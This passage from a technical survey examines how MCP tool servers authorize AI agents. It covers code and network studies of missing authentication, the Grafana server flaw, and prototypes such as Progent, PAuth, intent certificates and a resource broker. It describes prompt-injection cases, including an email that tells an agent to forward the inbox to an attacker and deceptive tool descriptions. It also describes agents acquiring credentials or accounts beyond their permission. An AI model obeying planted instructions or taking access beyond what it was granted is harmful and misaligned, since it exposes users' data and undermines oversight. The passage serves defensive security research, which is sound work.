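| First use | Only the domain name, with a prominent warning |
| After about 10 users | The large warning goes away |
| After about 100 users | The client's name appears |
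| After about 1,000 users | Its logo appears |
| After a manual review | A link to its website appears |

This lets new clients in without treating them as established ones. But the number of users is weak evidence of safety, since an attacker may be able to create accounts or behave well until the warning disappears. The thresholds would also have to be much lower for a company whose server has only 30 users.

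A list of approved clients is only as reliable as the method used to identify them. It works well for web clients with signing keys and fairly well for phone apps with attestation. For desktop assistants, it blocks unapproved clients that use their own IDs, but not a local program that uses an approved client's ID. The operator of a payroll server still has good reason to keep a list, preferably of clients that can sign. For a server that returns public documents, a list would mostly inconvenience people. If a server has to support desktop assistants, narrow scopes probably protect it better than a list, because they limit the damage even when the wrong program gets the token.

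## Two measurements of MCP servers and the Grafana flaw

Scopes and client IDs protect a tool server only if the server checks them when a call arrives. In 2026, two research teams measured how often MCP servers check their callers, one by analyzing source code and the other by probing servers on the internet. Their headline figures, 46.4% insecure and 40.55% without authentication, are close but measure different things, so one doesn't confirm the other.

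### Caller identity confusion

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, introduced the term *caller identity confusion* for a server that lets one caller benefit from an authorization that another caller obtained. One server they examined, which connects agents to the workplace messaging service Slack, logs in once when it starts and uses the same powerful token for every later call. Any program that can call the server's tools can therefore read and post messages without holding a Slack token, and Slack accepts the requests because the server's token is valid.

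This is another confused deputy problem, and the attacker doesn't have to steal anything. Huang and colleagues blame server developers more than the protocol. The protocol lets a server keep an authorization for later use but leaves the developer to tie it to a caller. They sort insecure servers into three patterns. The counts below are sums of their per-category results.

| Pattern | What the server does | Servers |
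|---|---|---|
| AuthNone | Makes no authorization check | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | Checks once, then reuses the stored result for every later call | 242 |
| AuthRuntime | Checks while running, but relies on a state held in memory or checks only some calls | 1,639 |

The counts add up to 3,160, more than the 2,846 servers judged insecure, so some servers must fit more than one pattern.

Only the second and third patterns match the definition of caller identity confusion. Servers in the first have no authorization check, though the result may be just as bad. These counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization. Even if no server fell into both AuthCache and AuthRuntime, the two would total 1,881 servers, less than a third of the sample.

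### Analyzing the code of 6,137 servers

Huang and colleagues took 6,137 open-source servers, written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, from two existing collections. About 85% had 50 or fewer GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. The sample is therefore more representative of the servers developers publish than of the servers people use.

Their detector, MCPAuthChecker, first finds the code that runs when a tool call arrives. It then follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. If the code contains a check but it's unclear whether the check applies to every call, the detector runs the server on the researchers' own machine and sends it test calls. If a call succeeds without an authorization failure, the detector treats the tool as usable under whatever authorization the server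 already holds.

The team tested the detector on 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript.

| Task | Missed, Python | Missed, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, Python | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 5.92% | 0% | 7.40% | 8.04% |
| Detecting authorization | 7.70% | 9.90% | 4.20% | 4.80% |
| Detecting what a tool can do | 6.00% | 4.00% | 9.00% | 8.00% |

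The 7.40% rate of false reports for Python tools doesn't fit the underlying counts. The detector reported 338 Python tools, including about 302 of the 321 real ones, so about 36 of its reports were false, or 10.7%.

The second row matters most for the headline figure. If "detecting authorization" means finding the checks in the code, as the wording suggests, each missed check could make a secure tool look insecure. Huang and colleagues don't estimate how this affects the count of servers. The sampled projects had about six tools each, so if a single insecure tool is enough for a server to count as insecure, a small error rate per tool could lead to a considerable error rate per server.

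The results also don't account for 737 servers, or 12% of the sample. They list 2,554 secure servers and 2,846 insecure ones, a total of 5,400, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The missing servers may be projects that the detector couldn't process, but that is a guess. The insecure share would be the reported 46.4% if all of them were secure, and 58.4% if all were insecure. Leaving them out gives 52.7%.

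Developer tools are insecure about as often as servers in the sample overall. Huang and colleagues call them particularly concerning because 52% are insecure, but that figure leaves out unclassified servers, while the overall figure of 46.4% includes them. Without the unclassified servers, the overall share is 52.7%. Developer tools still matter a great deal because they make up about two thirds of the sample and often combine several dangerous capabilities in one server.

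Popular projects don't seem to be more secure. Of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 stars, the detector judged 43 (65%) insecure, though the group is small. In a separate preliminary review of 87 popular MCP-related projects, the team found 8 (9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. The two groups may not contain the same projects, but the difference is a useful warning that many of the servers judged insecure have a weak pattern in their code, which is a much lower bar than a serious, exploitable flaw.

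### When a missing check matters on a local server

Huang and colleagues assume in their threat model that a user has already authorized the server and that an attacker can send it tool calls remotely. For many servers, the second condition is the harder one to meet.

Suppose the developer's assistant starts a document server on her own machine and communicates with it over standard input and output. The assistant holds the other end of that channel, so another program can't simply join in. That program could start a second copy of the server, but it would need the credential. If it can read the credential from the assistant's settings, it can call the storage service directly, as the PocketOS agent called Railway. A caller check would therefore add very little. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, likewise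 place such a server within the same trust boundary as the host.

This changes if the same server listens on a network port. Other programs on the machine can then send it calls, including programs that can't read its credential because the server runs in a container or under another account. The missing check gives those programs access they didn't have. If the port is open to the office network, it gives every other machine on that network the same access.

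A server with only one user can also have several callers. The developer might connect both her coding assistant and an experimental agent that browses the web. If she logs in to the document server so the assistant can use it, and the server keeps one authorization for all callers, the browsing agent can access her documents too. An attacker could exploit this without reaching her machine by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads. A caller check would keep that agent out, but it wouldn't help if the planted instructions reached the assistant.

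In the code study, Huang and colleagues tested local and network servers in the same way by putting a proxy in front of them that could deliver calls to either kind. A successful test therefore shows how the server treats a call, but not whether a stranger could have delivered one. The results also don't distinguish servers that people normally run over standard input and output from those that listen on a network. A server of the first kind with a single client may be reasonably designed even if the study labels it insecure.

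Huang and colleagues recommend tying each authorization to one caller and one connection. To do this, their sample code compares the name a client supplies when it connects with one stored beside the token. Unless the supplied name is verified separately, it is no better evidence of the client's identity than `clientInfo`. The sample also relies on an opening handshake that MCP has since removed. A server written for the July 2026 version could instead require a separate token from each client.

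### Probing 7,973 live servers

Zhou and colleagues studied servers that were running and reachable. They searched for signs of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each candidate an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

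| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Anyone who could reach one of the servers in the first row, 40% of the total, could call its tools, but some of these servers have nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, without giving its size, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and it gave access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The share of open servers with serious exposure is probably far below 100%, but it can't be estimated from the study.

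The percentages also depend on what counts as one server. The team removed duplicates by network address and port, so the same server running at ten addresses counts as ten. The effect could be large, because when the team later checked 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, it set aside 387 as duplicates.

In the second row, a server that requires a static key counts as authenticated, but the probe can't show whether each client has its own key or all clients share one. If they share one, the server can keep strangers out but may be unable to tell its callers apart.

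### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

Zhou and colleagues then tested how securely the OAuth servers handle logins. They first excluded servers without dynamic registration, because setting up a client by hand at each one would have taken too long, and then excluded others.

| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (All servers using OAuth) | | 2,428 |
| Didn't advertise dynamic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
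| Duplicate of another server | 387 | 731 |
| Required no authentication after all | 32 | 699 |
| Advertised registration but didn't support it | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or execution failed | 207 | 442 |
| Company access controls prevented testing | 316 | 126 |
| Returned a login result without any user action | 7 | 119 |

The team checked the remaining 119 for nine types of flaw and confirmed at least one on every server. These were the most common:

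| Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| An anonymous client can register any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| The server accepts a login with missing or weakened protection for the authorization code | 81 (68.1%) |
| The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 (60.5%) |
| The server doesn't properly check the return address against the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |

The first flaw lets an attacker register a client with a return address that the attacker controls. The attacker then sends the victim a login link for that client. If she follows the link and approves the request, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to her account. On 72 of the servers, the approval page hides the return address, which is her best clue that something is wrong.

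The failure of all 119 servers is less surprising than it sounds, because the team had selected servers that offer dynamic registration, and the most common flaw is a weakness of dynamic registration. It's debatable whether every case is a programming mistake. A server that accepts unknown web clients has to accept return addresses it has never seen before, so the finding is partly a criticism of open registration itself. Zhou and colleagues propose allowing only addresses that match approved patterns, which involves the same trade-off as an approved list of clients.

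Other flaws also contributed to the poor result. On 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%), the team found missing protection for the authorization code, an approval page that hid the return address, or both. A server can have either problem regardless of how its clients register, and both problems clearly go against OAuth or MCP guidance.

Still, the 119 are only 4.9% of the OAuth servers and 1.5% of all the live servers, and they are not a random sample. The 1,310 servers that didn't advertise dynamic registration were unlikely to have the most common flaw. The 316 behind company access controls may well be better protected than the rest, and the 207 that failed to connect or run could be better or worse protected. Zhou and colleagues rightly restrict their percentages to the 119. Their study shows only that at least 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers have a flaw. The true number is very likely much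 higher, but it can't be determined from this sample.

The individual findings are fairly reliable because the team checked them by hand. It confirmed 325 of the detection software's 379 alerts and rejected the other 54. The paper's counts for the nine types add up to 335, a small discrepancy that it doesn't explain. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Nine of the vulnerabilities received entries in the public CVE catalog, and seven of those concerned the registration of return addresses.

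### What the two designs can show

| Question | Code study | Network study |
|---|---|---|
| Does the server demand a credential as deployed? | No answer | Yes, for servers it could reach |
| Does the code tie an authorization to one caller? | Yes, subject to the detector's errors | No answer |
| Could a stranger reach the server? | No answer | Yes |
| Does it cover servers with private code? | No | Yes, if they are on the public internet |
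| Does it cover servers on private networks? | Only if their code is public | No |

The two headline figures can't be combined or used to verify each other. A server with no authentication check in its code may run behind a company gateway that has one. The code study would count that server as insecure, while the network study would count it as authenticated or miss it. If a server has a well-written check that is turned off, the code study would count it as secure and the network study would count it as unauthenticated.

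The code study found no authorization check in about a fifth of its sample, while two fifths of the live servers had no authentication. The samples are too different for this gap to show that many operators turn their checks off. The code study covered mostly obscure public projects, many of which may never have run on a network. The live sample consisted of servers people had exposed to the internet, including the test servers.

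The code study is useful to someone choosing a tool server mainly for its list of patterns to look for. The network study gives better evidence of current exposure, at least on the public internet. Neither study provides much information about a company's internal servers, where many of the most valuable tools probably are.

### The Grafana flaw

Grafana is open-source software that companies use to view measurements and logs from their systems. Its MCP server lets agents search dashboards, query data and change alerts. In the usual setup, the server makes every call to Grafana with the same token for a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

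In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported that callers could use this account without authenticating. Fogel (2026) explains in *Valid, But Never Issued* that when the server ran over a network, it checked the format of the *session identifier*, a value that links a request to earlier ones. It didn't check whether it had issued that value, so a caller could make one up in the right format, list the server's tools and call them. In Pillar's test, the requests reached Grafana with the service account's token, which the caller never had. Pillar ran the test on its own systems, not on a live Grafana installation.

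People have downloaded the server more than 1.9 million times from Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-made software packages. It isn't known how many of those copies ran on a network an attacker could reach.

A stricter check on the session identifier would not have solved the problem, because the server didn't authenticate callers and would have issued a valid identifier to anyone who requested one. A session identifier links a request to a conversation but doesn't establish who sent it.

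According to Fogel, Grafana disagreed with Pillar, replying that the server had shipped without caller authentication and that adding it was a security improvement, not a vulnerability fix. That is a fair description of the code, since there was no authentication to bypass. But anyone who could reach the server could use its account, and an operator who saw the server reject a malformed identifier could easily have believed that it was keeping strangers out.

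On 10 August, the day it accepted the report, Grafana released version 1.1.0, which lets operators require callers to present a bearer token. According to Grafana's release notes, the server then rejects any request without the token before any tool runs. If the operator sets no token, a server that listens for connections from other machines still starts but logs a security error.

Leaving the token optional keeps an update from breaking existing installations, but the operators least likely to read a log stay exposed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would favor a server that refuses to start without the token. In the README for version 2.1.1, Grafana promises this for a future major release, although the project had already moved from version 1 to version 2 without it. The Docker Hub image also runs in a network mode by default, even though the README says that most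 users will want standard input and output, a local mode that doesn't need the token.

Researchers studying the code would find the new caller check in version 1.1.0 but couldn't determine how many operators had turned it on. They could count them by probing servers, but only those on the public internet.

The new token is also a single value for all callers, so it keeps strangers out but doesn't distinguish one client from another. A server that uses it would move from the first row of the network study's results (no authentication) to the second (static token). If a company puts the server behind a login gateway, the server can instead forward each user's login cookie to Grafana. Grafana can then associate each request with a user, but the cookie doesn't identify the client.

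How much an unauthenticated caller could do depended on the other controls. Grafana documents the permissions each tool needs and lets an administrator restrict a service account to particular dashboards or data sources. It also suggests the built-in Editor role as a simpler setup, but warns that it is less restrictive. A caller would have had broad power to read and change things if the service account had the Editor role, but could only have read one dashboard if the account was limited to that.

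The server's read-only switch would also have helped because it applies to every caller, unlike a switch in one host. It removes the tools that change dashboards and alerts. By default, it also removes the SQL query tool, since SQL can change data.

Two related flaws let callers choose where the server sent requests. In July, Grafana (2026) disclosed that an unauthenticated caller could make the server send its service account token to an address the caller chose. Grafana's fix kept the token out of such requests, but the server still made them and returned the responses. In August, Grafana (2026) rated the remaining flaw critical, and version 1.1.0 removed the feature that caused it. Until then, someone without a credential could have combined this flaw with the missing caller check and used the server to read from systems on a company's internal network. A narrower service account would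 not have prevented this, because the server reached those systems through its place on the network, not through its Grafana token.

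## Research prototypes that limit permission to one task

A service account or an OAuth scope usually stays the same from one task to the next, even when a task needs less access. Several research teams have designed systems that work out a separate permission for each request. The designs differ mainly in how much of a tool call the permission covers.

The most modest approach is to keep OAuth scopes but choose them more carefully. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes MiniScope, a system that ranks scopes by which ones contain others. It then selects among them with an *integer program*, a calculation that finds the combination of whole items with the lowest total weight. Google publishes the scopes that authorize each method of 517 APIs, and where it lists several for a method, any one of them is enough. If neither of two such scopes contains the other, the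 ranking can't show which is narrower, so the choice depends on the weights someone assigned to them.

Even a well-chosen scope for sending email normally covers every recipient. Three other designs therefore check the contents of each call.

### Progent: rules about tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between an agent and its tools. Each rule in its policy allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a numeric limit or a text pattern. The checker applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it also returns the reason for a block to the agent, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

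In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from alice@gmail.com. The list turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account. By the time the agent is ready to post, the policy looks like this in simplified notation:

```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject == "TODOs for the week"
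allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

One of the 20 emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model follows them and proposes a `send_email` call, Progent blocks it because no rule allows that tool. The agent's next call, `send_slack_msg` to `alice`, matches the last rule, so Progent allows it.

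Nobody could have written this policy in advance, because the user didn't mention Slack in the request. A language model writes the first version from the request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as results arrive.

| New information | Proposed change | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for that one email | Uses this as the first policy |
| The to-do list | Allow three more tools | Asks for approval |
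| The user's Slack name | Limit Slack messages to `alice` | Applies the change automatically |
| Emails, one with planted instructions | Possibly allow `send_email` | Asks for approval, if the model proposes the change |

The second and fourth changes expand the policy, while the third narrows it. Progent tells them apart with a *solver*, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. A new policy P′ narrows the current policy P if P already allowed every call that P′ allows, written A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls P allows. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would not. If it finds any, the change expands the policy, even if P′ also removes other tools.

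The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. It holds even if an attacker has manipulated the model that writes the policy, as long as the approver rejects the attacker's changes.

Rules about arguments can allow some uses of a tool and block others, which tool switches can't do. For the developer who wants to close duplicates in `game`, a rule could allow `issue_write` only for that repository and only to set an issue's state to closed. The agent could then use her broad token without being able to copy text from `billing` into a new issue.

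An agent's developer can build Progent into the agent, or a user can route the agent's traffic through a Progent proxy. The proxy doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools that don't use MCP, which may include a shell. Either way, another client with the same token can bypass the policy, as it can with a host's tool switches.

### How well Progent worked

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that tools return. Both the agent and the policy writer ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

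| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no later changes | 2.5% |
| Every proposed change approved | 1.0% |
| A careful reviewer removes bad rules | 0% |

The Progent paper reports that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. The paper doesn't report how much time or money the extra model calls took.

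Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defense, similar to a tool switch, in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. This defense stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work. They attribute this to the fact that it ignores the arguments passed to tools, so a task that needs to send one message leaves the whole messaging tool available.

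On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions so similar to legitimate ones that the policy writer allowed them. Policies the researchers wrote by hand stopped all the attacks.

Progent has fewer attacks to prevent when an agent uses a newer model. In AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, succeeded without any defense, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

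For the table's last row, Shi and colleagues assumed a hypothetical reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments or add an attacker's address. The 0% therefore shows what careful review could achieve, not how real users would behave. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so real users would see few requests. But the researchers had allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools in advance, which probably kept that percentage low. A company that restricts what an agent reads can expect more requests.

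They also excluded two travel attacks that steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel. Progent isn't meant to stop these attacks, because the task itself may need the call that does the harm.

### Natural language slices: the server works out the call it should receive

An argument rule works best when someone knows the right value in advance. In a task such as "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account", the amount depends on the balance Citi reports. Rich Authorization Requests could specify the exact payment, but only after someone had calculated the amount.

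*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a scheme in which the user signs the text of the task and each server works out from that text which calls to expect. A language model at the server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines each call to that server. The result, called a *natural language slice*, specifies the tool, how to calculate each argument and any conditions that must hold.

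Suppose the user adds that the payment should happen only if the balance on her Citi credit card is over $1,000. Chase's slice would look roughly like this:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns the figure, $1,200, in a signed *envelope* that records both the value and the call that produced it. The agent sends this envelope to Chase and requests a transfer of $300 to Citi. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that the balance is over $1,000 and that $300 is a quarter of it, and accepts the payment. If a misled agent requests $301, or names John as the recipient, Chase asks the user about that payment. Without the envelope, the agent could claim that the balance was $4,000 and send $1,000.

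The server that owns the tool performs the check, so it applies whichever program the agent uses. PAuth treats the agent as untrusted and possibly infected with malware. It still depends on a trustworthy interface for signing the task, a user who reads the task before signing, secure connections and servers that report their own data accurately. It also depends on each server's model translating the task correctly.

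To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, which has 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that deviate from those tasks. They used GPT-4.1 for the translation, and three other models on some of the tasks. PAuth caught all 634 deviating calls. With the tasks in their original wording, it let 71 run without interruption and would have had to ask the user something in the other 29. Some of the wording was vague. One task, for example, asks the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack without naming them. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, PAuth let all 100 run without interruption.

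These results measure how well the servers recognize calls that fit a task. They don't measure how often an attacker succeeds or how well an agent works, because the researchers constructed the bad calls themselves instead of attacking a model. "Blocked" also means the server asks the user, who could still approve a harmful call.

The translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and every server involved has to do its own translation. In return, the user avoids many separate decisions, since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five.

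Exact matching has some odd effects. In one AuthBench task, a user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's slice searches the last ten transactions for an incoming payment of 10.00 and permits a refund to its sender, but doesn't check that the sender is the friend. It also requires the refund's subject to be "Refund", which the user never specified, so an agent that wrote "Repayment" would trigger a question about a valid transfer.

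Repeated calls may be a more serious problem. Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth leaves no permission behind after a task, but the check they describe has no step that marks a rule as used. A second transfer of $300 with the same envelope might therefore pass. They tested calls that changed arguments, used unrelated tools or skipped conditions, but they don't mention repeating a valid payment. They do discuss an agent replaying a call from another session, and they leave it to the server to prevent this.

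PAuth also reduces the user's privacy somewhat. MCP is designed to withhold the user's conversation from tool servers, but the PAuth prototype sends the full task text to every connected server. Chase also learns the user's Citi balance. Sharma and colleagues argue that a server can't check an agent's work against a task it hasn't received. That is true of their design, but a user may reasonably not want her bank to know why she is making a payment.

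### Intent certificates: limits on what a request may do

Zhu and Wang set looser limits in their June 2026 proposal to narrow an agent's fixed permissions for each request. A gateway in front of the application turns the user's message into an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of the kinds of action the message calls for, the data involved and the largest effect allowed. Fixed rules, a language model or a combination can write it. For the request "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", a simplified certificate might be:

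```json
{
  "intentClasses": ["create"],
  "resourceBounds": {"date": "yesterday"},
  "effectBounds": {"maxItems": 1, "maxAmount": 23.50},
  "reviewMode": "draft"
}
```

The gateway first hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover, such as those for exporting or deleting records. It then checks the arguments and likely effect of each call. For example, it turns an entry for 23.50, which fits the certificate, into a draft for a person to approve, but refuses an entry for 2,350 because it doesn't fit. Depending on the risk, the gateway can also execute a call immediately, ask the user to clarify or require a preview of the effect.

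The agent's fixed permissions remain the upper limit even if a certificate is wrong. The agent is also kept within the user's request only if the certificate is accurate, the gateway correctly predicts each tool's effects, and all calls go through the gateway.

For a request such as "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the gateway issues two certificates. The first covers only reading, and the second covers deleting one named record after the user has chosen it. This would suit the developer with duplicate bug reports, because she would approve closing a specific report instead of granting general permission to close reports.

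Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials on 34 tasks they wrote themselves, using three older open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next-80B). None of the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request ended in a completed unsafe action, but the gateway accepted an unsafe draft in 40 of them (20%).

None of the 108 legitimate trials finished without review. In 36, the agent produced a draft that a person could approve, and in 67 the model's tool call was malformed. Malformed calls caused most of the failures, so a better model might do much more useful work under the same rules. The slowest 5% of trials took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model.

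The absence of unsafe actions in these trials isn't strong evidence that certificates prevent them. Certificates run on top of OpenPort, an existing layer that turns risky changes into drafts, and Zhu and Wang didn't run these trials with OpenPort alone. In a separate scripted test of 176 cases, OpenPort alone also prevented every unsafe action. In a smaller scripted test, it let through one of seven unsafe actions, and adding certificates stopped it.

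A further experiment gave each model 54 tasks containing attacks, first with all the tools and then with only those relevant to the request. Unsafe proposals fell from 89% to 59% for Llama and from 93% to 70% for Qwen, but only from 50% to 44% for GPT-OSS. With a check on each call as well, the system accepted none of the unsafe proposals.

| | Progent | PAuth | Intent certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
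| Who writes the policy | A language model, with optional human rules | A language model at each server, followed by fixed software | Fixed rules, a language model or both |
| What it covers | Tools and arguments | Tools, arguments, calculations and conditions | Kinds of action, data and effects |
| Where the check happens | Between the agent and its tools | At each tool's server | At a gateway to the application |
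| What must be trusted | The first policy and the approver | The signed task, the translation and each server's own data | The gateway, the certificate and the predicted effects |

### When the model that writes the policy is wrong

In all three designs, fixed software makes the final check, so an attacker's text can't override a rule at that stage. But if a language model wrote the rule, an attacker may be able to influence that model, or the model may misunderstand the user.

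The designers defend against deliberate attacks mainly by limiting what the model reads. Progent's model writes the first policy before it has seen any outside data. Zhu and Wang's gateway accepts instructions only from the user's authenticated message, so a sentence in an attachment can't authorize an export. Sharma and colleagues claim that prompt injection can't reach a PAuth server's model, because the model has no access to outside data.

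That claim seems too strong, because the model also reads tool descriptions from all the connected servers, which reach it through an untrusted proxy. A hostile server could put instructions in its own description, and Sharma and colleagues don't explain how the other servers would detect this. Deceptive tools caused most of Progent's failures on ASB and 16 of the 40 unsafe drafts in Zhu and Wang's trials.

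Progent has another problem because its policy has to change during the task. Its model doesn't read the tool's result when deciding whether a change might be needed, but it has to read the result to write the change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted instructions could cause an update to loosen the rules. That critique doesn't mention Progent's solver, which in the current version detects any loosening and asks for approval. The objection still applies if the approver accepts changes that should be rejected.

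In the main AgentDojo test, the system approved every policy change automatically, so the solver prevented nothing. Only 1.0% of attacks succeeded because GPT-4o wrote sensible policies even after reading the planted text. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, including instructions to allow all tools, and found only a small increase in successful attacks. These results are encouraging about the model's judgment, but a future attack might fool it. The user would then be protected only by refusing the change, and in Anthropic's experiment most testers approved a dangerous command.

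Misunderstandings are harder to prevent because there may be no attack to detect. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when the request is clear. They add that an agent can restate an ambiguous task for the user to confirm. These are fair defenses of PAuth as an improvement on OAuth, but they leave the user with much of the practical work of preventing misunderstandings.

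They also reply that translation errors are rare and mostly harmless. PAuth sends anything unexpected to the user, so a mistaken rule will usually block a legitimate call. They argue that a rule could permit a harmful payment by accident only if it contained the attacker's account number or the wrong amount, which is very unlikely.

This is convincing for a wrong value but not for a missing condition. If the model left out the requirement that the Citi balance exceed $1,000, Chase would accept a payment the user had ruled out, and no coincidence would be needed. The four models made no such errors on the AuthBench tasks they translated, and two of the researchers checked the resulting slices by hand. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's tasks are favorable, and errors may appear in more complicated ones.

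Zhu and Wang's trials show that a model can easily omit or weaken a limit. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the certificate's limits on the amount or data were missing or too weak to stop an inflated entry. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the data limits in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS was the best at identifying data limits, yet it marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution. These rates don't apply to PAuth, which uses different models and a different format.

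Zhu and Wang propose treating the certificate as advice that fixed rules can override. They recalculated their results under stricter rules about limits. These rules would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but they would also have reduced the share of legitimate trials that produced a usable draft from 33% to 14%. The recalculation used saved records and was done after seeing the failures, so the rules might do worse on new tasks.

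For now, a model-written policy seems most useful as a second limit within a narrowly scoped token. If the model leaves out a condition, the token still limits the damage. The user also needs to see the important conditions, such as a maximum amount, in a form they can check before the task starts.

### Permission for what the agent acquires

All these designs decide whether an agent may make a call. But a permitted call can give the agent a new resource, such as a credential, an account or a computer in the cloud, and the original permission may not cover what the agent can do with it.

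*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud machine. The agent orders the right product at the right price, the payment clears and the provider delivers, so every check on the purchase passes. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which give the agent far more power than anyone intended.

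A spending limit doesn't solve this, because some resources are free. An agent allowed one active worker might register under four names and get four free workers. Refunds cause a similar problem. If the provider returns the money without canceling the credential, the budget looks unspent but the agent keeps its access.

The prototypes above would catch some of these cases. Under Progent, a new credential appears as text in a tool's result, and the agent can use it only through a permitted tool. But if the policy allows a general-purpose shell, the agent can send the credential straight to the cloud provider, much as the PocketOS agent did with a token it had found. PAuth protects only servers that have adopted it, so it wouldn't restrict an agent that opened an account somewhere else.

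Zhu and Wang propose separating the decision to deliver a resource from the decision to let an agent use it. A trusted broker receives the new machine or credential and quarantines it. The broker then finds out from the provider what the resource can do, rather than relying on what the agent ordered. It compares this with the task's limits and with everything the agent already holds, since permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may either read sensitive data or publish externally shouldn't acquire both abilities through separate purchases.

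If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, which checks every later use. In the $20 example, the broker would keep the administrator's credential in quarantine but would let the agent use a machine that really was isolated and read-only.

Cloud companies already make a similar distinction in some cases. On Amazon's cloud, permission to start a machine doesn't include permission to attach a particular identity to it. An administrator can use this to stop an agent from creating a machine with more permissions than it should have. Zhu and Wang want one method that also covers free accounts, credentials and newly created agents from any provider.

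Their tests mainly show that the prototype follows its own rules. It accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another 18 cases linked MCP calls to Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. The two legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container. The researchers specified these cases in advance, and the tests don't show how often real agents acquire excessive power or how well the method works with commercial providers.

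The design also depends on the provider to supply reliable information about each resource, and the broker has to reject anything it can't assess. The broker can't quarantine a credential that the provider sends directly to the agent, so Zhu and Wang would require a gateway that keeps the resource unusable until the broker approves it.

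## Shared keys, delegated tokens and the audit trail

The controls described so far act before a tool call takes effect. If a harmful call gets past them, someone has to find out who made it and prevent it from recurring. The main evidence is usually the *audit log*, a service's record of the requests it has handled. A service can record only what it receives, so the log's usefulness depends largely on the credential sent with each request.

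### One deletion, three log entries

Suppose a quarterly report is deleted from the document server's files, which a storage company keeps. The company's log records the deletion, but how much anyone can learn from the entry depends on how the customer issues credentials.

If a reporting agent and a cleanup agent share a service key, the entry might be:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-05T02:14:07Z", "operation": "delete",
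 "file": "reports/q3.xlsx", "key": "docs-service"}
```

Either agent could have made the deletion, because they share a key. Investigators may be able to tell which one did from the agents' own logs, if someone kept them. But if neither log contains the deletion, investigators can't tell whether a log is incomplete or someone else has the key.

Now suppose that the developer, Dana, logged in to the storage company through her coding assistant and then copied the resulting token into the settings of an experimental browsing agent. The field `sub` (for "subject") identifies the user:

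```json
{"time": "2026-10-05T02:14:07Z", "operation": "delete",
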